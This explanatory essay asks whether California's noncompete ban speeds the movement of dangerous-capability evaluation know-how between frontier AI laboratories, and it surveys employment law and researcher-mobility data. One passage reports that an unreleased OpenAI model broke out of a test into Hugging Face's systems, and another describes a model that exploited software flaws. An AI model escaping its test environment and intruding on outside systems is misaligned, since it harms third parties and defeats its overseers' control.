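# California's Noncompete Ban and the Movement of AI Evaluation Know-How Between Laboratories

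## Dangerous capability tests and the people who run them

Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's chief rivals among frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had been working on AI safety at Anthropic, as its Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The person in that role leads OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks from its own models. In much of the United States, an employer can make its staff promise not to leave for a competitor. California, where both laboratories have their headquarters, voids such promises, so someone who tests models for dangerous abilities can leave one laboratory and start at the other within days.

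Nothing in the coverage of the hire suggests that Scandinaro took anything confidential along. Still, it is an unusual job to fill from a competitor. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, gave the exact pay as $555,000 a year plus equity, and quoted chief executive Sam Altman on the problems of cyberattack, the release of biological capabilities, and the safety of systems that can improve themselves. People who do this work learn the most harmful things a new model can do, often before anyone outside the company does, and how to make the model do them. Some of that knowledge could hurt people if it spread, though some would make a rival's models safer.

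### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, for example in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. It measures what the model is able to do, which can be much more than it does in ordinary use.

Laboratories decide in advance which abilities would worry them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research itself. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. The help is measured against the tools available in 2021, so repeating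 what a search engine could already find doesn't count. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole process of making a threat without people.

### Who runs them

Most of the relevant evaluators are laboratory employees. Accounts differ on how OpenAI organises them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding anything and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that different people are responsible for different subjects. This probably limits how much any one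 of them could take to another employer, since the person who knows the cyber results best may not know much about the biology.

Governments also have testers. Britain's testers cover cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with the independent evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, a later model, OpenAI supplemented its own tests with outside tests of offensive hacking and of whether the model could plan laboratory work.

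These outsiders can get extensive access to a laboratory's models. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought (the working it produces before it answers) and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and began a pilot with on-site assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. People who don't work for the laboratories therefore hold some of the know-how, and a rule that binds only employees would not cover them.

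### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI staff describe what a model can do in a Capabilities Report and the protections around it in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI acknowledges that Anthropic's policy has a similar pairing, so an evaluator who moves between the companies will find some of the paperwork familiar. According to OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the model. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A High result means that safeguards must be in place before release, while a Critical result also requires them during development, even if the company has no plan to release the model.

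The clearest public example is a model called Astra, which OpenAI suspected in August 2026 might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that resolved the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI's staff built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

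OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company announced the Critical finding on September 1 and released the model two days later. In response to the evaluation, OpenAI had delayed parts of the work for several weeks, trained the model to refuse more requests (it refused 91.5% in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol), and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. A finding like this takes a company time and money to address, which gives competitors a reason to want to know about it early.

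The route may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considers the framework out of date and is rewriting it. Parts of the framework now also have to fit with the law, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

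The breach in Constantin's title shows what can happen when capability measurements are wrong. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

### Skill, memory and hazard

A large part of an evaluator's job is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability on a test, by prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. For example, a model asked to fill in a whole crossword in one reply may get half the squares wrong. The same model may finish the puzzle if it can suggest several answers to each clue, check the crossing letters and go back over its mistakes. The difference between the two scores is called the elicitation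 gap. It can be large, and the AI Security Institute cites research that found gains equivalent to using five to twenty times more training compute.

The software that makes the second attempt possible is called a scaffold. For the crossword, it would store the grid, give the model a dictionary, detect clashing letters and prompt the model to try again. Scaffolds for serious evaluations work similarly, but with command lines and web access.

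Much of this know-how can be written down, but some of it can't. An evaluator who has watched a few hundred failed crosswords can often tell at a glance whether the clue was too hard for the model or the dictionary had crashed, but would struggle to write down how. This is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and others learn by working alongside them. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It has produced a checklist for its staff but leaves the more intuitive parts to norms that its researchers work out together. It also considers current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks". If that is right, someone who changes laboratories may find that many old tricks don't work on the new employer's models. Their general sense of when to distrust a low score should transfer better.

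Evaluators also remember unpublished capability results, which are findings about what a model can do that the laboratory has not made public. If a company discovers that its next model can solve the hardest cryptic crosswords, which every model on the market fails, and keeps this secret until launch day, everyone who ran the test still knows. Frontier laboratories publish a lot about their evaluations. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanies the model, has separate sections on the evaluations for High and for Critical biological capability. But laboratories also choose what to withhold. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, noted that a METR report on Anthropic's research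 speed lacked many important data points because Anthropic did not let METR share them.

Evaluation know-how is everything a person must know to run a dangerous capability evaluation well, including confidential results. Most of it is harmless, even when its owner wants to keep it secret. The concern is the part that is also an information hazard, which is true information whose spread can cause harm. For example, the exact location of a rare orchid is harmless in itself, but botanists leave it out of their papers because collectors would dig the plant up.

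Some secret information, such as a laboratory's launch date, hurts nobody if it leaks. The two unreported flaws that Astra found were both secret and hazardous, and OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the repair, knowing about them is of little use to an attacker. Know-how of that kind stays useful and unknown to others only briefly, though skill at building scaffolds may last longer.

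### Four contracts

Employers have several ways to restrain a departing employee, such as an evaluator at laboratory A who has an offer from laboratory B. People often confuse these restraints.

Under a noncompete agreement, the evaluator has promised A not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, perhaps a year. The promise applies even if the evaluator knows no secrets. The evaluator cannot take the job at B until the year is up, and A does not have to pay a salary in the meantime unless the contract or local law requires it.

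A confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, lets the evaluator start at B the day after leaving A, but forbids them to disclose or use specified information, such as the scores of A's unreleased model. Even without a signed agreement, trade secret law gives A some protection if the information has value because it is secret and A has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. But A can't observe what the evaluator says in B's meetings. It is also hard to see how an evaluator could comply with a contract that forbade them to use a skill, such as spotting a broken test, rather than to repeat a score.

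Garden leave keeps the evaluator on A's payroll for, say, three months, with no work to do and no right to start elsewhere. Like a noncompete, it delays the evaluator's move to another employer, but the evaluator remains A's paid employee during the delay.

In a no-hire agreement, two companies promise not to recruit or employ each other's staff. An evaluator at one company has signed nothing, but gets no offer from the other and may never find out why.

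### From the law to a harm

Two questions follow. How much hazardous know-how travels when people change employers? And could any contract slow it down?

California's noncompete ban can cause harm by spreading dangerous knowledge only if four things happen. The law has to allow a job change that an enforceable contract would have prevented or delayed. Someone has to make that move. Hazardous know-how has to pass to the new employer, whether in conversation, in code or in the way the newcomer works. And someone has to use it in a way that leads to harm. Roughly, the harm the law adds in a year is the number of extra moves it causes, multiplied by the share of those moves in which something hazardous passes, the chance that its use does damage, and the size of the damage. If any of these factors is close to zero, the added harm is too.

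If an evaluator would have waited out a noncompete and then joined the rival anyway, the ban's only extra effect is that the know-how arrives some months sooner, which matters only if it would have gone stale in the meantime. Know-how that the new employer already had, or was about to work out for itself, adds little or nothing.

How the new employer uses the knowledge is the hardest link to judge, because it can do harm or good. A newcomer's account of what a rival's model can do might lead the new employer to pursue the same ability, or a working attack method might spread among colleagues until it reaches someone who should not have it. But the newcomer might also suspect that a reassuringly low score reflects weak elicitation, and rerun the test properly. Better measurement of this kind might have led OpenAI to monitor the model that got into Hugging Face.

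## How California law lets a researcher join a rival

Most American states enforce a promise not to compete if it lasts a reasonable time and covers a reasonable area, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California's employment rules. California judges reject such a promise without considering whether it is reasonable.

### One sentence from 1872

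California adopted the rule in 1872, according to the lawyers Perry and Howell, though some sources date it to 1941, when the legislature placed it in the Business and Professions Code as section 16600. Until 2024 the section was a single sentence, reproduced in full in *CA Bus & Prof Code § 16600* (California Legislature, 2016). Under it, a contract that keeps a person out of any lawful occupation or line of business is "to that extent void", unless an exception in the same chapter applies.

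A void promise has no legal force from the day the parties sign it. Suppose an evaluator at laboratory A has promised to stay away from competitors for a year, but leaves on a Friday and starts at laboratory B on Monday. The evaluator doesn't need a judge's permission to start, and A cannot get damages for the broken promise or an injunction, a court order that would keep the evaluator out of B's offices. The statute voids the contract only "to that extent", so the rest of it survives, including the salary, the share grant and the confidentiality clause.

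### Edwards and the narrow restraint

Even so, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepted noncompetes that barred a person from only a narrow part of their field. Under that approach, a laboratory might have enforced an evaluator's promise not to test models for biological risk at one named rival for six months, since the evaluator could still do almost any other job in AI.

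The California Supreme Court rejected this exception in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* in August 2008. Raymond Edwards was a tax accountant in the Los Angeles office of Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. To get the job, he had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served there. HSBC, which was buying part of Andersen's tax practice, offered him a position on the condition that he sign a document freeing him from the noncompete and giving up his claims against Andersen. He refused. According to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 44 Cal. 4th 937 (2008)* (2008), Andersen then fired him and withheld his severance benefits, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

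Edwards sued. The trial court upheld the noncompete as a narrow restraint, but the California Court of Appeal reversed in 2006, and the Supreme Court agreed with the reversal. Andersen had left Edwards free to work as an accountant for almost anyone except the firm's former clients in Los Angeles, but as Burnham Brown (2008) summarised the decision, that exception was enough to violate section 16600. TroyGould (2018) quotes the court's main argument, that legislators could have written the statute to ban only unreasonable or overbroad restraints if they had wanted to. GMSR's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP (2008) 44 Cal.4th 937* puts the result more strongly, as a rule against any noncompete that would in any way restrain an employee from working for another employer. GMSR was Edwards's law firm, but the words that legislators later added to the statute support its reading.

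The court also held that merely using an unenforceable noncompete could expose an employer to a claim for interfering with a former employee's prospects, according to Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008). If A wrote to B to complain about a void noncompete and B withdrew its job offer, the evaluator might be able to sue A for the lost job.

In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether section 16600 has a "trade secret exception", which would let an employer restrain someone's work to protect its secrets. An evaluator who knows the scores of an unreleased model is the sort of person a laboratory would try to apply such an exception to.

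### What changed in 2024

The legislature amended the statute in 2023, effective January 1, 2024. *Business and Professions Code section 16600* now requires courts to read the section broadly, in line with *Edwards*, and to void any employment noncompete, "no matter how narrowly tailored," unless it meets an exception in the chapter. Those exceptions concern the sale and break-up of businesses, not trade secrets. This probably closes most of the gap, at least for a clause that openly bars someone from taking a job.

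The legislature described this part of the amendment as a statement of existing law. It also added that section 16600 applies even if the person being restrained is not a party to the contract. Two laboratories that agreed not to hire each other's evaluators therefore could not defend the agreement on the ground that no evaluator had signed it.

A new section, 16600.1, deals with noncompete clauses that no court would enforce but that workers still fear. Britain has the same problem, although its law is different. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) cites a YouGov survey in which about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a noncompete. The British government worries that workers obey clauses that would fail in court because they fear a lawsuit and its costs. A researcher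 in San Francisco might obey a void clause for the same reason.

Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to put a noncompete in an employment contract, or to require an employee to sign one, unless an exception applies. Employers that had already used such clauses had until February 14, 2024 to notify current staff, and former staff employed after January 1, 2022, individually and in writing that the clauses were void. For a recently founded laboratory, that group includes most of the people it has ever employed. An employer that breaks these rules commits unfair competition under state law.

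The second new section, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, addresses contracts signed elsewhere. It makes a contract that is void in California unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer may not try to enforce it even if the person worked outside the state. An employer that signs such a contract with an employee, or tries to enforce one, commits a civil violation. Employees, former employees and job candidates can sue for an injunction, damages or both, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

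### Contracts from other states

In *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), the California Legislature gave its reasons for creating section 16600.5: talent now moves in a national market, remote work has grown, and employers elsewhere were trying to stop California companies from hiring their former staff. The executive-pay consultancy FW Cook (2023) gives the example of an executive who signs a noncompete with an employer in Texas, where the law allows it, and then moves to California for a new job. Before 2024, it was uncertain whether the Texas company could enforce the contract, and section 16600.5 is meant to prevent it from doing so.

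Whether a Texas court would agree is much less certain. Soon after the governor signed the bill, Mills and McLachlan (2023) asked how far California can bar out-of-state employers from enforcing contracts made elsewhere. A state's courts normally decide for themselves which state's law governs a contract, and they may think their own state has the stronger interest.

California law may not protect an employee whose noncompete is governed by another state's law. Michael Hermalyn lived in New Jersey and was an executive at DraftKings, a betting company based in Boston. His contract had a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. He left for a Los Angeles arm of Fanatics, a competitor, and argued that California law protected him. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), the federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from competing for a year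 anywhere in the United States, including California.

A researcher who leaves a laboratory's New York office for a rival in San Francisco could face the same argument. The researcher could sue in California under section 16600.5 while the old employer sued in New York, and the two courts might issue opposite orders. The result could depend on which court acted first, what the contract said about governing law and when the researcher had moved. Courts have not settled how far the 2024 statute reaches in such a case. The problem hardly arises when a researcher moves from one laboratory's San Francisco headquarters to another's.

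An employer in California might try to get around the noncompete ban by writing into the contract that Texas law applies and that a Texas court must hear any dispute. Section 925 of California's Labor Code mostly prevents this. An employer cannot require someone who mainly lives and works in California to take a dispute that arose there to another state's courts, or to give up the protection of California law. The employee can have such a term set aside. The rule applies to contracts made, changed or extended in 2017 or later.

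Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) identifies the main loophole in section 925, which does not protect an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. This hardly matters for most workers, but a candidate for a job like OpenAI's Head of Preparedness may well hire a lawyer to review the offer, and could lose a protection that a junior colleague keeps. A noncompete in that contract would still be void under section 16600.5, at least in a California court. It remains an open question, as Hermalyn found, whether a court in the state named in the contract would follow that section.

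### Founders who sell

The exceptions in the chapter apply to owners. Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008) lists them as the sale or dissolution of corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies. The sale exception protects buyers. Someone who buys a bakery, for example, pays partly for its regular customers, and gets much less than they paid for if the seller opens another across the street.

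Suppose a founder sells all her shares in a start-up that makes cyberattack evaluations to laboratory A and, as part of the sale, promises not to run a similar business for three years. Under section 16601, A can enforce this promise in the area where the start-up did business, for as long as A carries on a similar business there. Her first employee, who wrote half the tests but owned no part of the company, joined A in the same deal. He can resign after a week and take a job at laboratory B, regardless of what A made him sign.

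The exception for business sales protects what the buyer paid for, so it covers only owners who sell their stake. An employee with no stake may know just as much about breaking into computers as the founder does, so the exception is a poor tool for containing hazardous knowledge.

Laboratory researchers often hold shares in their employer, but a California court would probably not let A avoid the ban by giving every evaluator some shares, buying them back when the evaluator leaves, and calling this the sale of a business. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a clinic had required a doctor to buy a small block of its shares and agree to a noncompete. A state appeals court treated the purchase as a sham and refused to enforce the noncompete. A founder with a third of the company is in a very different position from an evaluator with a routine grant, though a court would presumably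 hesitate somewhere between the two.

Partners can make similar promises when their partnership breaks up or one of them leaves, and so can members of a limited liability company. Neither exception is likely to cover an evaluator on an ordinary employment contract.

### What a leaver still owes

The ban mainly applies after a job ends. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, notes that section 16600 does not cancel the duties employees owe during employment. An evaluator still employed by A can interview at B on a day off, but cannot secretly work for B or send it A's test results.

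After the move, A can still act against misuse of its secrets. Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, concluded after *Edwards* that an employer could probably still stop a former employee from soliciting customers if the employee was using trade secrets or other protected information to do it. Similarly, A could sue if an evaluator gave B a copy of A's private test questions, but it cannot block the evaluator from taking the job because this might happen. California courts also reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a court may block a new job because the employee could not avoid using the old employer's secrets.

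Employers who lose noncompetes tend to look for substitutes. The Department for Business and Trade expects that some British firms would respond to a ban with stricter confidentiality clauses and tighter limits on internal access to information. Others might take deferred pay away from people who leave for a competitor. California has begun to restrict some of the financial substitutes. Vaquill reports that a statute approved on September 30, 2026 will outlaw many terms that charge workers for leaving, in contracts made from January 2027.

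### Seattle, New York and London

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ people in or near Seattle, New York and London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The law in these places gives some idea of how long a laboratory could delay a researcher's move to a rival if California allowed it.

Washington State's law will become much more like California's on June 30, 2027, when House Bill 1155, signed by the governor on March 23, 2026, voids nearly all noncompetes, including those that employees have already signed. Until then, laboratories can still use noncompetes for well-paid staff. The current ban protects only employees who earn less than $126,858.83 in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026), and a frontier laboratory probably pays most of its evaluators more than that. Under current law,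 according to Fennemore, a noncompete is presumed valid for up to 18 months. An evaluator who resigns in Seattle this winter could therefore wait many months before joining a rival if the laboratory enforces the contract.

Employers in Washington have until October 1, 2027 to tell people in writing that their noncompetes are void (Cates, 2026, *Washington State Bans Non-Compete Agreements*). Some researchers may therefore go up to three months without knowing they are free to leave. The act also treats lawsuits filed before June 30 separately, which could give an employer a reason to sue early (Epstein Becker Green, 2026).

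Washington's new definition of a noncompete is broad enough to include agreements that require a worker to repay or forfeit pay or benefits if they take up lawful work, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026). The ban might therefore apply to a laboratory that cancelled an evaluator's bonus because they had joined a rival. As in California, someone who sells a business can still make a binding promise not to compete.

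New York has no such statute, and its courts enforce noncompetes that they find reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a nearly complete ban in 2023, but she was willing to sign a narrower bill and had proposed protecting workers paid less than the state's median wage (Duane Morris, 2025). A later bill stalled in the state Assembly's labor committee in 2025. Its sponsor reintroduced it largely unchanged in 2026, and the state Senate passed it 40 to 21 on June 3. The bill has not become law. It was still in the Assembly's labor committee that month, and the legislative session ended in early June (Seyfarth, 2026).

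Even if New York passed this bill, it might not cover the evaluators who know the most. It exempts workers who average at least $500,000 a year in cash pay, a threshold OpenAI's Head of Preparedness would meet on salary alone. For these workers, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the 2025 version capped noncompetes at one year and required the employer to offer a year of paid garden leave. A New York laboratory could still keep a senior evaluator from joining a rival for a year if it paid for the leave.

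UK law is closer to New York's than to California's. An employer can enforce a noncompete only if it can show that the clause is reasonable. Even so, the Department for Business and Trade estimates that around 5 million employees in Great Britain have one. Over 40% of people who earn £100,000 or more do. The clauses typically last about six months, and a court is likely to accept more than twelve only in exceptional circumstances. If a California laboratory could use typical British noncompetes, a rival that hired one of its evaluators would wait about six months for that person to start.

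Some people in British AI consider noncompetes a serious obstacle. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published an open letter calling for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to the Ukrainian news report *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026). In the same report, British start-ups and investors complain that California's refusal to enforce noncompetes puts them at a disadvantage.

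The UK prime minister, Burnham (2026), said on October 9 in *PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit* that the government would legislate so that noncompetes no longer stop promising start-ups and growing firms from hiring. It isn't clear what this will mean for a move between two large laboratories. Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, found that the speech gave neither a scope nor a timetable, and reported that financial lobby groups wanted the clauses reformed but kept. Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, also pointed out the missing detail on the day of the speech. The autumn Budget added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

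The promise warrants some caution. In May 2023 the previous government announced a three-month limit on noncompetes and then did nothing. The options in the 2025 working paper ranged from a limit on length, through a ban below a salary threshold, to a complete ban. A ban below a salary threshold would probably change nothing for most laboratory evaluators.

### The federal rule that never took effect

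For a few months in 2024, it seemed that federal law might make most of these differences irrelevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had issued a rule against almost all employee noncompetes in the United States. Ferguson (2025), who had voted against the rule as a commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that it would have invalidated thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states.

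A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in August 2024, before it took effect, because the FTC lacked the authority to make it. In a separate case in Florida, a judge blocked the rule only for the company that had sued. According to Hughes Hubbard, that judge reasoned that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to make a rule of such economic importance. The FTC appealed both decisions, but after its leadership changed, it announced that the commissioners had voted 3–1 on September 5, 2025 to drop the appeals and accept the loss of the rule. The appeals court in the Texas case dismissed the appeal three days later, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had helped bring the challenge.

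The FTC can still challenge particular noncompetes, and Paul Weiss expects it to proceed case by case. That could help someone in New York whose employer imposes an excessive noncompete, but it makes little difference to an evaluator in San Francisco, whose noncompete is void under California law even without the FTC's rule.

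## How many researchers move between AI laboratories, and what the ban adds

In the year to August 2026, about three in five of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind went to one of three big competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported these figures, from the British data company Zeki Data, in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

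Zeki followed 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled that August. It counted research scientists, applied scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", a common job title at AI laboratories. It left out managers, executives, interns and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. It may also have missed people who put little about their careers online.

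The figures cover DeepMind staff worldwide. Many of those who left probably worked in London and never in California, so California's ban may not have affected their moves.

### How often people leave

Zeki also reports that DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures among researchers and engineers fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026. The table shows Zeki's figures alongside those of SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles.

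| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |

A high number of hires per departure doesn't mean few people leave. A laboratory that tripled its staff in a year could lose a tenth of the people it started with and still hire 21 for every one who left.

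Zeki's growth figures allow a rough estimate of the share of staff who leave each year. If OpenAI starts a year with 1,000 researchers and engineers, grows by 97% and makes 5.7 hires per departure, about 206 people leave during the year, or 14% of the average headcount. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 72 departures, or 4%. The growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone, so the true percentages could be quite different.

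Compared with the figures above, SignalFire's retention data imply a similar departure rate for OpenAI and a higher one for Anthropic. If people leave at a steady pace, OpenAI loses about 18% of its staff a year and Anthropic about 11%. SignalFire relied on self-reported profiles, and its Meta figure covers the whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. It also left out newer laboratories such as xAI.

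According to SignalFire's report, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. These ratios don't show how many people moved, which matters a lot for the spread of know-how. A ratio of eight to one could mean eighty people against ten, or eight against one.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to map AI workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by keyword. The 10% of companies that hired the most took 56% of the AI workers who changed employer in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet the group of companies at the centre of the network kept changing. In the United States,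 about 27% of them dropped out of that group in an average year, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers.

So AI staff were already moving among a shrinking set of big recruiters, none of which was sure to keep its place. The study is less useful for understanding today's frontier laboratories because its data end in 2022, before most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth, and because it treats each corporate group as one employer, so DeepMind is counted as part of Alphabet.

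### The people who know the evaluations

None of these datasets has a category for people who run dangerous capability evaluations, and nobody seems to have published a count of them. Zeki also excludes managers, and therefore the heads of safety teams, who probably see the widest range of unpublished results. The remaining evidence is a handful of moves that journalists chose to report, nearly all by senior people.

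The most relevant move is Dylan Scandinaro's in February 2026, from Anthropic to head of preparedness at OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that Scandinaro no longer held the post by August 18, but not whether Scandinaro had also left the company. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named a successor. The Decoder described Scandinaro's earlier job only as AI safety work, so it is unclear how many of Anthropic's test results Scandinaro had seen.

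Jan Leike, head of safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, went the other way and joined Anthropic. Andrea Vallone later followed and now reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In three years at OpenAI, Vallone founded the Model Policy team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. In her last year there, she led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness.

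That work is serious, but knowing how to do it would not help anyone make a weapon. Vallone may well remember unpublished facts about the models she worked on, but her move and Leike's are better evidence that senior safety staff can move to rival laboratories than that they took hazardous know-how with them.

Johannes Heidecke is closer to the kind of person at issue. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021, became head of safety systems in 2024 and left in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists the company's evaluations of dangerous capabilities among Heidecke's responsibilities. Probably few people knew more about what OpenAI's unreleased models could do, but that knowledge would reach a competitor only if Heidecke went to work for one.

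Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In July 2026 Weng announced that she was leaving the start-up, and within days she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve their successors. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* counts her as the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Enforceable noncompetes at the two companies could have delayed both the founding of Thinking Machines and her return to OpenAI.

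Not every safety leader who leaves a laboratory joins another. Gizmodo's list of safety leaders who left OpenAI includes Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on "AGI readiness" and left in October 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things a person can.) A list of departures is therefore a poor measure of how often know-how reaches a rival.

### Gilson's account of Silicon Valley

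Long before the frontier laboratories existed, scholars argued about whether California's law explains why its engineers change jobs so often. The economic geographer AnnaLee Saxenian wrote in 1994 that Silicon Valley's computer companies kept innovating partly because skilled employees quickly left firms with poor designs for firms with better ones. In 1999, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson added a legal explanation. He argued that each employer wants to keep the engineers it has trained, even if the region as a whole gains when they move. Employers elsewhere can use noncompetes to keep them, but California's could not, because of what Gilson considered an accident of nineteenth-century lawmaking.

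*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) turned the argument into a small mathematical model in which several firms each try a different design for the same computer part. The more firms there are, the better the best design is likely to be, and the region benefits if workers can then move to the firm that found it. But employers and workers have less reason to pay for training if part of the benefit will go to the worker's next employer.

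Which effect is larger depends on how much workers gain from moving. With *g* firms in the region, adding another raises output if a worker who moves keeps more than (*g* − 1)/(3*g* − 1) of the value they create in the new job. That threshold is one fifth with two firms and approaches one third as the number of firms grows. Well-paid AI researchers probably keep more than that. However, the model doesn't account for harm, and a region could gain from the movement of people whose know-how is dangerous to everyone else.

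Fallick and colleagues then tested Gilson's idea with the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. Since 1994, its interviewers have asked people who had a job the month before whether they still work for the same employer. The sample covered 1994 to 2001 and included 44,202 men with at least four years of college who lived in metropolitan areas with clusters of computer companies. In an average month, 2.41% of them changed employer, or about 29 job changes a year for every 100 men.

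Computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in clusters outside California. Computer workers elsewhere in the state did too, which suggests the cause isn't specific to the Valley. In other industries, however, Californians changed employers no more often than workers outside the state.

The ban alone does not easily explain the result for other industries. It protects accountants and shop managers as well as programmers, so if it were enough to make people move, they should move more too. Fallick and colleagues had predicted the difference, reasoning that reshuffling staff is most useful where innovation is valuable and uncertain. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that California's computer companies have a different culture. Fallick and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that the ban was responsible.

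Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman went further in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), arguing that differences in noncompete law cannot adequately explain why Silicon Valley pulled ahead of the Boston area, its main early rival. They also reexamined the studies said to link noncompetes to less movement and less innovation, and found them weaker than people assume. They think Gilson's admirers overlook that a company may invest more in its people and its research when it can expect to keep them.

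Their criticism mainly weakens the claim that the ban made Silicon Valley rich. The ban's effect on the spread of evaluation know-how depends on whether it makes people more likely to join a competitor, which it could do even if it did nothing for innovation. Their point about investment does apply to evaluators, since a laboratory that expects to lose them might train fewer.

### Michigan and Hawaii

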